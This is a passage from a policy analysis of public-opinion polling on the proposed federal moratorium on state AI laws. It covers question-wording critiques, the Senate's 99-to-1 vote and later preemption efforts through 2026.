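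Parts of AIPI's June 2026 survey are open to the same criticism. AIPI says that it used balanced framing and "no advocacy-push items". But the question offering a choice between no regulation and required safeguards listed bioweapons and loss of human control among the risks that safeguards would address, and mentioned no downsides of safeguards. In another item, AIPI asserted that there is "a serious risk of losing control" of AI systems and asked respondents to agree that Congress should address it. The question on state laws gave no arguments, but its middle option was ambiguous.

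AIPI's best defence is that it publishes its full wording, so readers can see that "indefinitely" came from the report and not the question. Its 2023 comparison with YouGov could not test the wording. The poll with Ball is better evidence about wording because an opponent of the bill helped write it, but it was about a state safety law, so it cannot show that a question on a federal ban was worded fairly.

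### Polls from sponsors without a stake in the ban

Polls by news organisations and universities have found widespread worry about AI, which is consistent with opposition to the moratorium but does not show who people want to make the rules. Bull (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, reported that 64% of Americans held that view in an October 2026 poll by the AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research. A University of Massachusetts Amherst poll found that 60% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans thought AI would threaten the future of humanity (*Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue*, Cobb County Courier).

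Researchers at the University of Maryland did more to ensure that respondents heard both sides. In a survey described by CISSM, the university's centre for international and security studies, they had people judge arguments for and against regulating AI programs that make decisions. The arguments against regulation were found convincing by 59% to 69%, and those in favour by 77% to 84%, so many people must have found both sides convincing. In the end, 79% wanted such programs to pass a government test before use. High agreement with a single argument, such as TechNet's statements about startups, is therefore weak evidence of which policy someone would choose after hearing the other side.

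The Fox News poll of December 2025 came closest to the question of who should regulate AI. Its 1,001 respondents were randomly sampled from a national voter file, which avoids the bias of panels that people choose to join. Balara reported that 8 in 10 favoured a careful approach and 2 in 10 preferred to move fast to stay ahead of countries like China. Concern about China was common in TechNet's polls, but most voters evidently did not think it justified rushing.

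When Fox asked who should oversee AI, 28% of respondents chose the technology industry, 26% state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president, while about 1 in 10 wanted no regulation. The margin of error was 3 points, so the top three were effectively tied. Together, 35% chose Congress or the president, more than chose the states but about half the share that chose a national policy in TechNet's survey three weeks earlier. In TechNet's November poll, 49% chose Congress when asked whether the decision on AI laws should come from Congress, the president or someone else. Those options did not name the states or the industry, which more than half of Fox's respondents chose.

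## How the polls were used in the Senate fight

By the last week of June 2025, senators could consult two national polls that found the moratorium unpopular and a third, from TechNet, that found wide support for a single national policy. The public record of the debate contains many appeals from governors, attorneys general and legislators, but hardly any polling.

### How the provision fell

Opponents first tried to remove the ban on procedural grounds. On June 3, Senator Markey announced that he would raise a point of order, arguing that the ban had no effect on the federal budget. The parliamentarian's approval of Cruz's rewritten text made the point of order unlikely to succeed, so opponents needed a simple majority for an amendment to strike the provision. Democrats and the independents who caucus with them held 47 seats, so they needed at least four Republican votes.

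Republicans who wanted to dissent had allies in their own party. In May, 40 state attorneys general from both parties asked Congress to drop the ban, and the letter from 260 state legislators followed on June 3. By the end of June, 17 Republican governors also opposed it, according to Cantwell's account in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*. Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas led the governors.

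Four Republican senators, including Blackburn, had opposed the ban from the start, according to Andrews's IAPP article *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law moratorium as compromise falls through*. The House was also a risk, because it had passed the bill by a single vote. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, had voted for the bill without knowing that it contained the ban, and said she would not support a final version that kept it.

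On June 29, Blackburn and Cruz agreed on a five-year compromise that briefly seemed to have rescued the provision. The next day, a coalition of over 130 organizations (2025) warned Senate leaders that the undue-burden condition would defeat the exemptions for child safety and artists. Blackburn abandoned the deal less than 24 hours after making it and joined Cantwell, Markey and Susan Collins, a Maine Republican, in proposing to strike the whole provision. She blamed "problems with the language" (Brown and O'Brien, 2025, *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*).

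Blackburn's change of side may have decided the outcome. Privacy Daily's *State Lawmakers Renew Bipartisan AI Effort After Moratorium Fails in Senate* (2025) counted at least four Republicans on record against the ban that night, after Blackburn left the deal and Collins joined the opposition. With the 47 Democrats and independents, that made 51 votes. Without Blackburn there would have been 50, and an amendment fails on a tie unless the vice president votes for it. The 51 is a minimum, because other Republicans may have been ready to join.

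Cruz withdrew the compromise a few hours later. The Senate Press Gallery (2025) logged his speech at 4:04 a.m. on July 1, the start of voting at 4:09, and the result, 99 to 1, at 4:24.

### Why 99 to 1 overstates the opposition

Cruz himself voted to remove the ban, as did Bernie Moreno, who had argued that regulating AI was a federal matter. Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, was the only senator who voted to keep it.

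Once the compromise had failed, the ban was almost certain to lose, so its supporters had little to gain by voting for it. Opponents could also easily turn such a vote into a campaign advertisement about children and technology companies. According to the Congressional Record (2025), Angus King of Maine warned colleagues that night that voting against his amendment on billionaires' taxes would make "a really good ad" in November 2026. Before the AI vote, Cruz acknowledged that many of his colleagues "would prefer not to vote" on it. Tillis's vote fits this account, since he had announced that weekend that he would not seek re-election, but a single vote cannot confirm the explanation.

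The 51 known opponents are therefore a better guide to how divided the Senate was on June 30 than the 99. Cruz said the compromise "would have passed easily", but there was no roll call on it to test his claim. He had reason to exaggerate, but Jim Steyer, the head of Common Sense Media and an opponent of the ban, also said that hours before the vote it had looked as though it might survive.

Some campaigners still treated the Senate vote as a measure of public opinion. Route Fifty's *Senate overwhelmingly passes amendment removing state AI moratorium* (2025) quotes Alexandra Reeve Givens, head of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, as saying the vote reflected "just how unpopular" the ban was among voters and state leaders. She was probably right about the voters, but the polls are much better evidence for that than a vote in which even the ban's sponsor sided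 with its opponents.

### Who cited which poll

Journalists and campaign groups cited the polls during the fight. On May 29, Common Sense Media published the Echelon poll and called on the Senate to strip the ban from the bill. On June 17, Tuquero's fact-check for PolitiFact cited the poll as a sign of popular support for regulation but did not mention that the poll's sponsor was campaigning against the ban.

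The Institute for Family Studies published its YouGov poll on June 25, six days before the vote. PYMNTS, a news site covering payments and technology, reported the 3-to-1 margin and that twice as many Trump voters opposed the ban as supported it. In the Consumer Federation of America's *CFA AI & Privacy Top 10*, Winters put the poll's 55% figure directly after an appeal to senators to remove the provision. Neither Tuquero nor Winters quoted a poll question or mentioned TechNet's poll.

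Public Citizen's *Bipartisan Opposition to Cruz’s AI Moratorium Gains Momentum* said polling showed the ban to be "massively unpopular", but named no pollster. The group's later list of polls puts a 2023 AIPI survey immediately above the heading for Echelon's poll on preemption. A hurried reader could credit AIPI with Echelon's result, though there is no evidence that anyone did.

The senators cited no polls in their own statements. Markey spoke five days after the Echelon release and relied on the 260 legislators and 40 attorneys general. (The Congressional Record's *AI Civil Rights Act* (2025) attributes his speech to Senator Merkley, but the Office of Senator Edward Markey's *Markey Blasts Republican Efforts to Ban State AI Regulation* (2025) confirms that Markey gave it.) Cantwell's release after the vote listed governors, attorneys general and advocacy groups from left and right. Blackburn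 (2025), in *On AI, Congress Just Provided a Huge Win*, also cited governors and attorneys general, although she counted 37 attorneys general rather than 40.

Cantwell's side of the Commerce Committee also published two collections of statements against the ban. *10 Organizations, 10 Different Reasons to Oppose the 10-Year AI Moratorium*, which may have appeared before the Institute for Family Studies released its poll, quotes the institute on state laws against pornographic deepfakes. *What Others Are Saying About the Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment* quotes Common Sense Media on protecting children but doesn't mention its poll, which Echelon had released a month earlier. Both groups had paid for polls showing public opposition, but in the coalition letter they signed on June 30, the last day of the fight, they argued about the ban's text and cited no polling.

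None of these documents names AIPI, and AIPI did not sign the coalition's letter, so searches did not confirm the claim that AIPI was cited in the debate. AIPI could still have been cited elsewhere, for example in Cantwell's June 29 floor speech or in a private briefing for a senator's staff.

### Whether the polls changed votes

Blackburn explained several times that she wanted to protect children and Tennessee's musicians, thought technology companies would exploit conservatives, and believed states should be free to act until Congress did. Gold and Curi (2025), in *Where the dividing lines fall on the state AI pause*, reported that some Republicans objected in defence of states' rights in general, while others wanted to keep state laws they believed protected conservatives from online censorship. Republican senators who had championed the broadband programme were still working out how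 the ban might affect grants in their states.

These explanations leave out public opinion, but that is weak evidence because politicians rarely admit to following polls. The timing is more informative. Both polls showing opposition to the ban were public by June 25, yet Blackburn still agreed to a five-year version on June 29 and rejected it on June 30, with no new poll on the ban in between. Scrutiny of the compromise text had changed, including warnings that it would not protect her state's ELVIS Act. The polls may have strengthened her original opposition, but they do not explain her final decision.

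Shortly before the AI vote, the Senate rejected an amendment from Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont to cut drug prices and expand Medicare, the federal health programme for older people. Sanders had told the chamber that "poll after poll" showed over 80% support for both measures. The amendment needed 60 votes and got 47, none of them from Republicans. The Senate defeated the AI ban that same night, although the reported public majority against it was smaller, in the high fifties.

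This fight was different because Republicans were already divided over AI. A poll may carry more weight when a party is divided, because it can reassure a senator who is already inclined to break with the party. Republican governors could also reassure such senators, and were probably better at it, since a senator has to work with the governor of their state and answers to the same voters.

Public opinion could also have reached senators by means other than polls. Campaign groups gathered more than 60,000 signatures against the ban, and parents whose children had died after online harms wrote to lawmakers. Winters told The Markup that pressure from advocacy groups was key to the defeat, though he had an interest in saying so because his own organisation was one of them. But Cruz, on the losing side, also blamed "outside interests", naming China, California's governor and a teachers' union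 leader, among others, but not the Republican governors.

Better evidence would have to show senators changing their positions. Party leaders' private vote counts from before and after the polls came out on May 29 and June 25 would show whether any Republican switched then or only after the governors' letter. Staff emails or later interviews could show whether anyone in a wavering office had read the polls. State-level polling would help too, because Republicans from the states most hostile to the ban should have defected first if voters were decisive. If broadband money was decisive, the defectors should have come from the states with the most of it to lose.

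The national polls cannot supply that test. About 2% of Americans live in Tennessee, so the YouGov sample of 763 would have included about 16 Tennesseans. The margin of error for a group that small is

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 16) ≈ 0.245, or about 25 points.

Blackburn could have learned almost nothing from it about her own voters.

### Later attempts at preemption

The next attempt came in November 2025, when House leaders considered adding preemption to the annual defence bill. This time both sides had polls ready. The Institute for Family Studies announced its 3-to-1 result on November 21 through EIN Presswire (2025), and within four days TechNet and Demand Progress had each finished interviews for their own surveys. By December 3, Transformer reported that the attempt had failed.

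The polls may have contributed to that second defeat, but the defeat is poor evidence that they did. Most of the senators and state officials who had fought the ban in June were still in office and could object again. Public opinion and organised opposition were both against the ban each time, so neither defeat shows how much each contributed.

President Trump's executive order is a more useful comparison. Transformer published a leaked draft on November 19 that would set up an "AI Litigation Task Force" to challenge state laws, and Trump signed an order that December. There is no sign that voters had grown more supportive of preemption in the meantime. Trump did not need a Senate majority, and the polls did not stop him. Senator Edward Markey responded with a bill to stop the administration from carrying out the order, according to his office's *Senator Markey Statement on Trump Executive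 Order*. An executive order has less legal force than an act of Congress, and opponents dispute whether it can override state law at all.

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed a draft bill that would block state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Unlike the 2025 moratorium, the draft offered federal rules in return, including twice-yearly audits of the leading AI companies. That made it closer to the national policy TechNet's respondents had preferred.

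House Democrats still rejected the draft within hours of its release, as Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reported, and labour unions and consumer advocates also objected. They could not have been reacting to a poll on the bill, because nobody had had time to conduct one. AIPI began interviewing for its survey six days after the release, but its question on state laws did not describe the bill.

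State legislators organised against preemption again when 203 of them opposed a later proposal. In *203 Legislators Announce Opposition to Proposed AI Regulation Moratorium Policy*, the office of state senator Mike Moore reminded Congress of the 99-to-1 vote. Moore objected to blocking state laws unless Congress worked with the states on comprehensive federal protections, a position close to Blackburn's in 2025.

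The matter was still unsettled in December 2026. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reported that EPIC had contested every federal move towards preemption since December 2025 and argued that neither a president nor an agency could erase state AI laws. Democrats had won both chambers of Congress in the November midterm elections and were due to take control in January. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expected the patchwork of state laws to outlast the elections but thought the new Congress could produce a federal standard.
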